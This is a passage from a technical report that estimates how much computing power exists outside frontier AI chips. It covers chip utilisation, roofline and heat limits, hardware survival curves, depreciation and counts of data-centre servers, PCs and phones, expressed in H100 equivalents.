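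The H100 equivalent of AI Impacts' best guess for graphics processors alone, 3.95 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, also depends on numeric precision. Dividing it by the H100's 32-bit speed gives 59 million H100e. But Nvidia's flagship gaming cards of 2020, 2022 and 2025 are only twice as fast at 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit sums as at 32-bit arithmetic, and many older processors are no faster at all. If the whole stock ran between one and two times as fast at 16 bits as at 32, it was worth 4 to 8 million H100e for 16-bit training. The data-centre chips in the total would raise that range somewhat, but not to anywhere near 59 million.

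### Keeping the arithmetic units busy

Peak speed assumes that numbers arrive as fast as the arithmetic units can use them. Whether they do depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves from memory. Engineers estimate the result with a simple formula called the roofline model:

**attainable speed = the lower of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)**

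The two limits meet at the "ridge point", which is peak speed divided by bandwidth. At 16 bits, an H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and moves 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so its ridge point is about 295 operations per byte. A program that does fewer operations per byte leaves arithmetic units idle.

Generating text for one user falls far below that level. *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of technical notes, explains that a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and that each step multiplies the model's weight matrices by a single column of numbers. Each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. At that ratio, the H100 can sustain at most 3.35 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of its peak.

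Training avoids this limit by processing many tokens together. If the chip fetches a large weight matrix once and applies it to 500 tokens, it performs about 500 operations per byte, well above the ridge point. Training batches contain far more tokens than that, so the largest multiplications in training are limited by arithmetic, although the smaller steps between them are still limited by memory bandwidth.

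By this test, most ordinary hardware is no harder to keep busy than an H100, because its arithmetic is slower relative to its memory. The RTX 5090 has a bandwidth of 1.79 trillion bytes a second, which gives it a ridge point of 117. A server without matrix units might move 0.4 trillion bytes a second, for a ridge point of about 25. Typical laptops and phones have ridge points of 60 to 80 when their graphics processors run the computation. A server with matrix units is closer to the H100, at about 270.

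Memory bandwidth is slowly falling further behind computing speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the memory bandwidth of AI hardware doubles only about every four years. Between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 5090, 16-bit speed nearly tripled while bandwidth did not quite double.

Memory size is a tighter limit. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each of a model's parameters, or weights, to store the weight, its latest correction and running averages of past corrections. An H100's 80 gigabytes can therefore hold about 5 billion parameters, an RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes about 2 billion, and a phone's memory well under 1 billion. Larger models have to be spread over many devices, which causes losses discussed in "How much of it one state could take over".

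### Heat

Nvidia bases its gaming cards' peak ratings on the boost clock, which a card reaches when temperature and power allow. The RTX 5090's boost clock is 2.41 billion cycles a second, and its guaranteed base clock is 2.01 billion. At its base clock, the card would run 17% below its rated speed.

Phones lose more of their peak speed because they have no fans. The front and back of a large phone have a combined area of about 0.024 square metres. Still air and radiation together remove roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree the case is warmer than the room. A case 20 degrees warmer than the room, which is already unpleasant to hold, sheds about 5 watts. Flagship phone chips can draw 10 watts or more at full speed, so they have to slow down within minutes. Speed falls less than power because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage, so a phone that halved its power might keep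 60–80% of its speed. Constant charging would add more heat. Thin laptops have the same problem in a milder form.

### Utilisation in real training runs

The best measurements of sustained speed come from large training runs on AI chips. Google reported that training its PaLM model used 46% of the 16-bit peak of 6,144 TPU v4 chips. In 2024, Meta reported 38–43% for the largest Llama 3.1 model, on up to 16,384 H100s. Linking the chips together lowers both figures, so a single chip on a suitable task could do better.

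Utilisation over the whole calendar period is lower. AI Impacts puts PaLM's training at 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 64 days, an average of 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is 27% of the peak speed of 6,144 chips at 275 trillion operations a second each. The difference is partly because Google used only half the chips for some of the run, and interruptions presumably account for much of the rest.

Training in 8-bit arithmetic is faster, but by much less than the doubling on the specification sheet, because some steps still need higher precision. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely at 8 bits on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, with the same 8-bit speed but slower links between chips. The model used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion training tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million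 chip-hours for this stage, which implies about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, or 17% of the 8-bit peak.

Half the 8-bit peak, or 990 trillion operations a second per chip, was therefore a generous assumption for calculating how long 16 H100s would take to reach each treaty limit. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the chips would take 2.5 times as long, or about 18 days instead of 7 for the lowest limit of 10²² FLOP.

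Software can matter as much as hardware, at least for running models. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an article from an investment firm, describes an AMD chip that went from 192 to 3,660 tokens a second in three months, after programmers made three changes to an open-source program. Nobody has put comparable effort into training large models on phones or office laptops, so utilisation on these devices would probably be poor at first and could improve a lot.

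### The discount for each class

The safest starting point for every class is dense 16-bit speed, or 32-bit speed for processors that have nothing faster. The ranges below apply to one device running a task that fits in its memory. Only the range for AI chips is based on measurements. The others are judgements based on the roofline calculation, cooling and the state of the software. The last column uses the middle of each range, and 40% for an H100.

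| Class | Utilisation | Basis | Devices equal to one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre AI chips | 35–45% | Reported by Google and Meta for large runs | 1 |
| High-end gaming cards | 30–45% | Similar design to AI chips, lower ridge point, less memory | 5 |
| Servers without matrix units | 30–50% | Low ridge point and good cooling | 100 |
| Servers with matrix units | 20–40% | High ridge point, less mature training software | 8 |
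| Laptops | 20–40% | Limited cooling, little training software | 160 |
| Flagship phones | 10–30% | About 5 watts of sustained cooling, almost no training software | 500 |

Matching an H100 takes about nine times as many flagship phones as the 57 estimated from 8-bit peak speed. For gaming cards and older servers, an estimate made the same way would be off by a factor of about two.

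## From sales figures to hardware still in use

No country keeps a register of working computers, so analysts estimate the installed base from sales. For each past year, they multiply the number of devices sold by the fraction still in use and by the speed of that year's devices, then add up the years:

**capacity today = sum over sales years of (units sold × fraction surviving × speed per unit)**

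If a country bought 10 million laptops in 2021 and 60% of them are still in use, that year adds 6 million laptops at 2021 speeds to the total. CAICT calculates its total for servers this way, and AI Impacts does the same for GPUs, but CAICT stops counting every server after six years, while AI Impacts assumes that each year's GPUs go out of use gradually.

### Survival curves

A survival curve gives the fraction of devices still in use at each age. CAICT's is the simplest kind, a fixed lifetime after which every device vanishes at once. A normal curve spreads the retirements evenly on both sides of the mean. Engineers who study failures often use a Weibull curve, in which the fraction surviving to age *a* is:

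**S(a) = exp(−(a/λ)ᵏ)**

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets how the risk changes with age. If k is 1, the risk is the same every year. If k is below 1, the risk falls with age, as when faulty units fail early and the rest last. If k is above 1, the risk rises with age, as when parts wear out. The three curves in the table all have a mean of six years.

| Age in years | Fixed lifetime | Normal (standard deviation 1.5 years) | Weibull (k = 2) |
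|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 82% |
| 5 | 100% | 75% | 58% |
| 7 | 0% | 25% | 34% |
| 9 | 0% | 2% | 17% |

When sales are steady, the fixed, normal and Weibull curves all give the same stock, which equals annual sales times the mean life. When sales grow, the shape of the curve makes a small difference. At 20% growth a year, the stock is 3.65 times current annual sales with the fixed curve, 3.58 with the normal curve and 3.36 with the Weibull curve. The mean life therefore matters more than the shape, except when counting old hardware. Nine years after a sale, the Weibull curve leaves about seven times as many devices in use as the normal curve.

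### How long GPUs physically last

AI Impacts modelled lifespans as normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. It based its best-guess mean of six years on anecdotal claims that GPUs last five years under heavy use and seven or more under moderate use. Its low case used a mean of three years because it read a study of the Titan supercomputer as showing that GPUs in data centres usually last about that long.

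Titan ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States from 2012 to 2019 and had 18,688 GPUs. *GPU lifetimes on Titan supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyses more than 100,000 GPU-years of Titan's operation. Engineers had to rework the GPUs' mechanical assembly twice and their circuit boards once.

The records don't support a typical life of three years. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) examined the 19,319 GPUs that went into service before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) had one of the two main kinds of failure, an uncorrectable memory error or a lost connection to the CPU. Lost connections peaked at around 3.5 years, as did the first of two waves of memory errors. But those peaks describe only the GPUs that failed, and the other 78% had no failure on record when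 observation ended.

Statisticians call those 15,099 GPUs "censored" because we know only that each lasted at least as long as it was observed. Not all of them ran until 2019. The records cover more than 30,000 GPUs for 18,688 positions, so engineers must have installed over 11,000 replacements, far more than the recorded failures required. Many of the GPUs they removed were presumably still working. Dividing 100,000 GPU-years by 30,000 GPUs gives a little over three years each, but removals and the final shutdown shortened that average, so it is not the average lifetime either.

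The Titan data also show that one curve can fit a whole class of hardware poorly. Min and colleagues needed a mixture of two curves for the memory errors alone. They left out the GPUs that arrived from 2016 onwards because those GPUs had a different failure mechanism and few of them had failed.

A GPU's position in the cabinet also affected how long it lasted. The cooling unit was at the bottom, and Clark, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* that GPUs in the top third lost their connections soonest. In their model, GPUs in the bottom third lasted about 1.9 times as long before such a failure. *SSH-Net* (2026) reports that the top third also did worse on memory errors. Better cooling within one machine thus made nearly as much difference to lifetimes as moving from AI Impacts' low assumption to its middle one.

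There is less evidence on newer chips. TrendForce, a market-research firm, describes a calculation based on Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, faults in GPUs interrupted the run 148 times and faults in their memory 72 times. Counting each interruption as a dead chip gives a loss of about 9% of the chips a year. If that rate stayed constant, half the chips would still be working after seven and a half years. The true loss was probably lower, because a restart or repair can clear some faults. But the rate could rise as the chips age, and 54 days is too short a period to tell.

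GPUs in the Titan supercomputer had roughly 4 recorded failures per 100 GPU-years, a rate too low to empty a data centre in three years. Most chips that leave service that early do so because their owners want newer ones.

### How long owners keep hardware

Cloud companies publish depreciation periods for their servers, the years over which they spread a server's cost in their accounts. These periods look like lifetimes, and they have lengthened. Data Center Frontier's *Sturdier Servers* gives three years for Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2020, while theCUBE Research lists four years for all three at that date. Microsoft moved from four years to six in July 2022, and credited better software and advances in technology, according to filings quoted by Hudson Labs. TheCUBE Research lists six years for Google's parent company, Alphabet, from 2023.

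Companies have recently both lengthened and shortened the period over which they depreciate equipment. Amazon raised it from five years to six for its servers in 2024, then returned to five for some of its equipment in 2025 (Amazon, 2026). Meta raised it to 5.5 years for certain servers and network equipment, and expected the change to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion (Meta, 2025).

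These figures are weak evidence of how long hardware stays in use. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) explains that accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use an asset, which is not a physical property of the asset. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years can properly write them down over three years, even if the buyer runs them for another three. Companies also change their plans. Amazon took a charge of about $920 million for early retirements and related costs when it shortened its depreciation periods.

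Investors disagree over whether the periods are too long. According to the National Law Review, the investor Michael Burry argues that the real replacement cycle is two to three years, while Nvidia replies that its customers use four to six years, based on what they have observed. Fortune (2026) reports a similar argument that hardware is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its costs. Cooper finds the companies' estimates reasonable.

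That dispute is about how long a chip is economically worthwhile, but an inventory of what a government could run depends on how long the chip works. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that an old chip that still works was not necessarily a good investment. A chip that loses money can still compute, and a government with a strong reason to train a model might not need it to be profitable. Five to six years is therefore a fair central estimate of how long a cloud company keeps a server, but the server could probably run for longer.

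For consumer devices, the nearest equivalent is the replacement cycle, the time between one purchase and the next. As a rule of thumb, companies replace laptops every three to five years, while people replace home computers after five or more years and phones after three to four. A replacement cycle covers only the first owner. If people replace their phones after three years and half of the old phones go to someone else for two more, the mean life is four years. Software can also end a device's use before its hardware fails. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, but PCs that cannot run Windows 11 are as fast as before.

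### When the assumed lifetime matters

How much an error in the assumed lifetime affects the total depends on how fast the compute sold each year is growing. That compute is the number of units sold multiplied by the speed of each, so it can grow 20% a year even when unit sales are flat, because new models are faster.

The table sets the latest year's sales at 100 and adds up either the last three years or the last seven.

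| Yearly growth in sales, measured in compute | Stock with a 3-year life | Stock with a 7-year life | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 253 | 433 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 211 | 282 | 1.34 |
| 150% (2.5-fold) | 156 | 166 | 1.07 |

At 20% growth, hardware sold four to seven years ago adds 180 to the total, so choosing the longer life raises the estimate by 71%. At 2.5-fold growth, it adds only 10, which raises the estimate by about 7%.

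If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the last two years would make up 84% of all the compute ever sold, so Epoch AI can ignore retirements in its counts of AI chips. With 20% annual growth, they would make up 31%, so a count of PCs or ordinary servers needs a defensible estimate of how long the machines stay in use.

The shortcut also fails for older accelerators, even though they are AI chips, because they were all sold years ago. A chip from mid-2021 is now about five and a half years old. About 65% of such chips would still work under AI Impacts' best-guess curve, but only about 5% would under its low curve. If a treaty froze chip production, the shortcut would similarly fail for newer chips, because the stock would then depend only on how many existing chips still worked.

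### Errors in the sales figures

The number of units sold is often an estimate. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's unit sales by dividing revenue by likely prices. This method gave 2.54 million Blackwell-generation chips for the period up to October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia disclosed. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times the estimate, even though the AI chip market is unusually well documented.

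Figures for PCs and phones usually count shipments from the maker to distributors and shops, not sales to users. The two can differ a lot in a quarter when shops stock up or clear their shelves, but over several years the difference mostly cancels. If shops and distributors hold two months' worth of stock and devices last five years, counting the unsold devices inflates the installed base by only about 3%.

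Fast growth makes retirements less important for AI chips, but it makes the delay between delivery and use more important. Epoch AI counts chips once customers have received them, and installing them takes time. If the stock is growing 2.5-fold a year and installation takes three months, the chips in operation have about 20% less capacity than the chips delivered. At 20% annual growth, the same delay makes a difference of about 4%.

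Replacement parts can also inflate a count. Adding up the GPUs delivered to Titan without subtracting the ones engineers removed would have overstated its size by at least 60%.

Repair can keep hardware in use after a device fails. A technician may move a graphics card from a broken PC into a working one, or use parts from several dead laptops to keep another running. Survival curves based on first failures leave out this additional use, but curves based on devices still in use already include it.

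Resale lengthens a device's life and sometimes moves it to another country. Used phones and computers tend to flow from richer countries to poorer ones, so national sales figures overstate the stock of the exporting country and understate that of the importing one. Cross-border resale doesn't change the world total, unless the sales data include refurbished devices and so count the same phone twice.

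Many old phones and laptops sit unused in drawers. An inventory includes them if it removes devices only when they physically fail, but not if it removes them at the end of a typical replacement cycle. The installed base covers only devices in use, so it excludes them even though some would still turn on. They have less compute than the same number of new devices. If speeds rise 20% a year, an eight-year-old phone is less than a quarter as fast as a new one.

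The hardest errors to correct come from unstated definitions. For example, the market reports that AI Impacts used have an unclear scope. It may also be unclear from the free summary of a PC report whether the count includes tablets. Someone who combines a report on PCs with one on graphics processors could count the same processor twice, once as a component and once as part of a computer. Such errors can be larger than all the others because they can add or remove a whole class of device.

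### Checking the result against devices in use

The best check on an estimate based on sales is an independent count of the devices in use. Household surveys record which devices people use, and companies that make operating systems or run game platforms can count the machines that connect to their services each month.

Such a count can test the assumed lifetime directly. Suppose people in a country buy 10 million laptops a year, and a survey finds 55 million in use. If sales have been steady, the mean life is 5.5 years. An analyst who had assumed four years would have estimated 40 million laptops, 27% too few. If unit sales had grown 5% a year to reach 10 million, the same survey would imply a mean life of about 6.2 years, because people would have bought fewer laptops in the earlier years.

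Surveys that ask for a device's age are even more useful, because they supply points on the survival curve. If shops sold 12 million laptops seven years ago and people still use 3 million of them, the seven-year survival rate is 25%. Researchers can then check whether an inventory is wrong about old devices in particular, which they could not tell from a single total.

Household surveys miss offices and schools, and people forget to report devices they rarely use. A platform's count misses machines that never connect, and may count a computer twice after its owner reinstalls the software. Neither source measures speed, so the analyst still has to match each device to a model or year of sale.

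Nobody publishes a comparable survey of data centres. Rajgopal tried to reconstruct the age of Meta's AI chips from public data, and chose Meta partly because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals. Meta also doesn't rent computing power to others, which makes its figures easier to interpret. For companies that disclose less, outsiders have to infer the age of their chips from spending and depreciation periods.

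## General-purpose servers in data centres

At the end of 2026, data centres probably hold about 77 million servers that have CPUs but no AI accelerators. Their combined peak speed is roughly 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 4.9 million H100e, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 9.6 million. Matrix units account for more than four-fifths of the central estimate, although fewer than a third of the CPUs have them.

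### How many servers are in use

Most research on the number of installed servers has been done by people who study the electricity use of data centres, because they need to know how many servers there are. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) is an influential example, and it came with detailed data on server stocks by region. Those data are a poor basis for a current estimate. According to *Server stock data* (Hintemann, Hinterholzer and Konrat, 2024), they come from a 2018 white paper by the network-equipment maker Cisco, which did not explain how it got them.

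Hintemann and colleagues estimated the number of servers worldwide by multiplying sales figures from seven market analysts by assumed lifetimes of 5 to 6 years. Their estimates for 2024 range from 63 to 107 million, with a middle estimate of 78 million. The range is wide because the analysts' figures for 2024 sales varied from 14 million to 20.7 million. Most analysts survey companies in the market, and the big cloud companies are reluctant to disclose what they buy. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, counts the main circuit boards that factories produce, which makes it easier to include servers that cloud companies order directly from manufacturers.

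The top of that range now looks too high for 2024. It appears to depend on a forecast DIGITIMES made in 2021. DIGITIMES has since put 2025 shipments at 15.6 million, 4.8% more than in 2024, which implies 14.9 million for 2024. Other firms count fewer. For example, Gartner's *Market Share* report (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.94 million for the second quarter of 2025, a rate of under 12 million a year.

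Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has a more detailed model for the United States, which uses shipment data bought from the market-research firm IDC. Its latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the country had 30.9 million servers in 2024, up from 16.3 million in 2018. Some of that growth comes from the model's assumption that an ordinary server stays in use for 5.7 years from 2023, compared with 4.4 years up to 2019. This change would raise the stock by about 30% even if sales stayed flat. Gartner expected the largest cloud companies to replace 20% of their general-purpose servers in 2024 (*Forecast Analysis*, 2024), which gives some support for a life of about five years.

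The International Energy Agency (IEA) applies the laboratory's method to the whole world. *Energy and AI* (2025) projects that the number of servers will grow by more than 60% by 2030, and attributes about a third of the increase to longer server lifetimes. The IEA also warns that all historical figures for data-centre electricity use are modelled and that data on accelerated servers are scarce. The laboratory and the IEA both rely on IDC's shipment data, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

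A current world total needs two more years of sales. Hsiao (2026), in *Global server market and shipments, 2026*, a DIGITIMES report, forecasts growth of 19.2% this year, which would bring shipments to about 18.6 million. For 2021 to 2023, the middle estimate from Hintemann and colleagues implies an average of about 14 million a year. With a life of 5.7 years, the sum in millions is:

**18.6 + 15.6 + 14.9 + 14 + 14 + (0.7 × 14) ≈ 87**

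The estimate would be about 60 million servers with Gartner's lower counts and a five-year life, and about 105 million with the DIGITIMES counts and a seven-year life.

### CPU-only servers and the CPUs inside AI servers

The 87 million servers include AI servers, which have host CPUs that load data and manage the accelerators. Market analysts count the whole machine as one server, while Epoch AI's sales data cover only its accelerators. For example, Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of closely linked chips, holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, but Smith and colleagues count it as 18 servers.

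Mercury Research, another market-research firm, counts the CPUs themselves. Its figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue*, cover x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. The main alternative is Arm, a design that other companies license for their own chips.

| Count | CPU-only servers | Host CPUs in AI servers | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
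| Server totals from DIGITIMES, IDC, and Hintemann and colleagues | Included | Included as part of each server | Not counted separately |
| Mercury Research's x86 total | Included, except Arm | Included, except Arm | Excluded |
| "Conventional" servers in Smith and colleagues | Included, except those configured for AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Epoch AI's chip sales | Excluded | Excluded | Included |

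Some servers configured for AI have no accelerators, only two CPUs with extra memory and faster networking, so they count as CPU-only machines here. The laboratory's earlier report could also misclassify servers because it held the total number fixed, which meant that a lower estimate of GPU sales automatically raised its estimate of ordinary servers. Smith and colleagues removed that link between the two estimates.

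Smith and colleagues put the US stock of accelerated servers at 4.2 million in 2024 and annual shipments at more than 1.5 million, rising to 4.4 million in 2030. If shipments rise linearly, the United States will have about 8 million accelerated servers at the end of 2026. That may be too high, because Smith and colleagues assume that all custom AI chips go to the United States. A world total of 10 million allows for machines in other countries. This is about 11% of the 87 million servers in data centres worldwide, slightly above the IEA's projection that the share will stay below 10% until 2030. That leaves 77 million CPU-only servers, and an error of 3 million in the accelerated total would change that number by about 4%.

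GPU servers accounted for $68.9 billion of the server market's $122.6 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). AI servers are a small part of the stock but cost far more each, so spending on servers is a poor guide to the number of ordinary ones.

Host CPUs, the CPUs in the same machines as AI chips, are non-frontier compute under the definition used here because Epoch AI does not count them. They might add about 1 million H100e. The estimate below leaves them out because a treaty that monitored AI chips would probably cover the whole machine. They also add little to the computing power of those machines, since a pair of 32-core CPUs with matrix units has about 2% of the 16-bit speed of eight H100s.

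### From servers to CPUs

Most servers have one or two sockets, each of which holds one CPU. In the IDC data for the United States, one-socket servers made up 7% of shipments in 2018 and will make up about 30% in 2028. Nearly all the rest have two sockets. IDC counts every socket, including empty ones, so an average of 1.7 CPUs per server is reasonable and gives about 131 million CPUs.

Intel and AMD shipped nearly 20 million data-centre CPUs in 2025, according to Mercury Research. IDC (2025) projected that Arm machines would be 21.1% of that year's server shipments. Applying that share to the DIGITIMES total leaves about 12.3 million x86 servers, which would need 21 million CPUs at 1.7 each. This is close enough to Mercury's count to suggest that the DIGITIMES total is nearer the truth than Gartner's, which implies only about 16 million CPUs.

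Arm CPUs are harder to count because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba design their own and do not sell them on the open market. Tom's Hardware infers that there must be millions, because smaller numbers would not justify the cost of designing a chip. IDC attributes the rapid growth of Arm servers mainly to large rack systems for AI, so Arm's share of CPU-only servers is probably below 21%.

### Speed by generation

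The peak speed of a server is:

**sockets × cores per CPU × operations per core per cycle × clock speed**

A core is one of the largely independent processors that make up a CPU. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) found that servers in a popular database of speed tests had about 150 cores per CPU, while those in a more representative database had about 50. IDC's data on shipped servers agreed with the lower figure. Manufacturers tend to submit their best machines for speed tests, so an estimate based on published results could be three times too high.

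The number of operations per cycle varies even more. An Intel core does 64 with its 512-bit vector units, which process a row of numbers at once, and 1,024 with its matrix units. Cores with 256-bit vector units do only 32. Some newer vector units also accept 16-bit numbers, which doubles their rate.

For a server with two 40-core Intel CPUs running at 2.5 billion cycles a second, the two results are:

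- Vector units only: 2 × 40 × 64 × 2.5 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s
- Matrix units: 2 × 40 × 1,024 × 2.5 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

The next table applies the formula to the 131 million CPUs. It uses 16-bit speed, or 32-bit speed where a CPU has nothing faster. The core counts and clock speeds are representative values. The number of CPUs of each kind is a judgement based on release dates and approximate market shares, so the individual rows are less reliable than the total number of CPUs.

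| Kind of CPU | Millions in use | Cores | Operations per core per cycle | Clock (billion cycles/s) | Total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, no matrix units | 52 | 28 | 64 | 2.5 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Intel, matrix units (from 2023) | 39 | 40 | 1,024 | 2.5 | 4.0 × 10²¹ |
| AMD, designs before late 2022 | 7 | 40 | 32 | 2.8 | 0.3 × 10²⁰ |
| AMD, designs of 2022–2024 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 2.8 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
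| AMD, designs since late 2024 | 9 | 80 | 128 | 2.8 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Arm CPUs | 12 | 80 | 64 | 2.7 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
| All | 131 | | | | 4.8 × 10²¹ |

If software used only the vector units, the total would fall to 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 1.1 million H100e. The share of CPUs with matrix units is hard to estimate because Intel kept selling older models after 2023, and its newer line of CPUs with many small cores lacks matrix units.

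At 32 bits, the same fleet can do 7.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. CAICT estimated that ordinary servers could do 4.97 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at that precision in 2023, so the two estimates are consistent if capacity has grown by about 17% a year. That is plausible, since the number of servers has been growing by around 6% a year and newer CPUs have more cores.

### Low, central and high estimates

| | Low | Central | High |
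|---|---|---|---|
| All servers | 60 million | 87 million | 105 million |
| CPU-only servers | 50 million | 77 million | 95 million |
| CPUs per server | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Share of CPUs with matrix units | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Speed per CPU with matrix units (trillion FLOP/s) | 82 | 102 | 123 |
| Speed per other CPU (trillion FLOP/s) | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Total peak speed at 16 bits (FLOP/s) | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 9.5 × 10²¹ |
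| H100e at 16 bits | 1.8 million | 4.9 million | 9.6 million |

The speeds for CPUs with matrix units correspond to 32, 40 and 48 cores. The low and high columns assume that every factor errs in the same direction, so the true value is more likely to be near the middle than at either end.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of servers and the share with matrix units. With everything else at its central value, changing the number of servers from low to high raises the total from 3.1 × 10²¹ to 6.0 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Changing the share with matrix units from low to high raises it from 3.6 × 10²¹ to 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Better sales data could resolve only part of this uncertainty, because a count of servers does not identify the CPUs inside them.

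### Who owns the servers and how busy they are

Ownership has shifted towards a few cloud companies. Hsiao reports that cloud data centres received 57% of the servers shipped in 2025, up from 49% in 2024. If the share was about 45% in earlier years and is again 57% in 2026, cloud companies hold about 44 million servers, including AI servers, or about half of the world's total. They probably have more than half of the computing speed, because their machines are newer on average.

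Server ownership is less concentrated than figures for buildings suggest. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that 74% of US servers were in hyperscale or colocation data centres in 2023, up from 20% in 2014. Hyperscale centres belong to the largest technology companies, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google own more than half of them. But a colocation centre rents space to many businesses, which often own the servers inside, so one building may contain servers belonging to hundreds of companies.

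These servers are already in use, though seldom at full load. The laboratory's model assumes the following average loads, as a share of the most work a server can do:

| Type of data centre | 2014 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own and small data centres | 11% | 20% |
| Colocation | 21% | 35% |
| Hyperscale | 45% | 50% |

The numbers are assumptions that follow trends from an earlier study, not measurements across the fleet. If half of the world's servers run at hyperscale loads and the rest at 20–35%, the average load is about 40%. Load differs from utilisation as defined earlier, which compares sustained speed with peak FLOP/s. A server can be fully busy serving web pages and running databases while its matrix units are idle, so the fleet uses far less than 40% of its peak arithmetic speed.

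The other 60% is not necessarily available. Companies keep spare servers for busy hours and breakdowns, and a training program would compete with existing work for memory and network capacity. A government could obtain some computation without stopping other services, but using most of the servers' peak speed would displace them.

### How AI agents changed CPU supply in 2026

AI agents have made ordinary servers scarcer. A language model runs on accelerators, but when an agent compiles or tests a program or searches a database, it usually uses CPUs. *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes renewed attention to the ratio of CPUs to GPUs in large data centres. Hsiao expects the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to make cloud and AI companies buy more CPU servers. Running models also adds some demand directly.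 In January, TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) predicted that Google and Microsoft would buy more general-purpose servers for this work.

Manufacturers have struggled to keep up with demand. TrendForce's *Extended Component Lead Times Weigh on General Server Growth* (2026) reports that suppliers prioritized more profitable parts for AI servers. TrendForce therefore cut its forecast for total server growth in 2026 from nearly 20% to about 13%. Revenue from x86 servers fell 2.9% year over year in the first quarter, which IDC attributed to limited supply rather than weak demand.

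Prices rose as a result, by more than $1,000 on some server models, according to Shilov's *Intel confirms price hikes on select consumer and server CPUs* (2026). Later in July, AsiaOne's *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (2026) reported that Chinese buyers were making longer commitments to secure processors. James's *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* (2026) put the price increase at over 40% and noted that the deals guaranteed volumes for about a year but did not fix prices.

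Shipments have grown despite the shortage. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026), updated in October, gives growth of 15.4% in the second quarter and about 12% for the full year. If IDC's figure is right rather than DIGITIMES's higher one, 2026 shipments will be about 17.5 million instead of 18.6 million, which would lower the installed base by just over 1%. The shortage could affect the installed base more by delaying retirements, because owners who cannot get replacements have a reason to keep old servers running. Each extra year of service adds about 14 million machines.

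New buyers are also turning to Arm. TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) reports meaningful extra demand from Amazon's and Google's own CPUs, and Mercury Research expects Nvidia to ship about 4 million CPUs this year. Many of these will be host CPUs, but Nvidia also plans racks that contain only its Vera CPUs, for running AI agents. A treaty that defined AI hardware by its accelerators might not cover those racks, even though Nvidia makes them for AI work.

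## Personal computers, game consoles and phones

Consumer devices outnumber servers by nearly a hundred to one. People use roughly 1.8 billion personal computers, 320 million game consoles, and 5.5 billion phones and tablets. At 16-bit precision, these devices have a combined peak speed of about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP/s, or 25 million H100e, with a plausible range of 13 to 40 million. The central figure is five times the estimate for CPU-only servers. PCs account for more than half of the total, mostly because of separate graphics chips, which fewer than one in five PCs have.

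A phone or laptop may have three units that can do the arithmetic: a CPU, a graphics processor and an NPU. They usually share the same memory, power supply and cooling, so they cannot all run at full speed at once. The totals below therefore count only the fastest unit in each device at the chosen precision.

### How many PCs are in use

Microsoft (2026) said in an April earnings call that more than 1.6 billion Windows devices are active each month. Other PCs, such as Macs and Chromebooks, run different systems. If Windows runs on about 85% of PCs, the world has about 1.9 billion PCs. Microsoft did not define "devices", and its figure may include tablets and virtual machines, so 1.8 billion is a safer central estimate.

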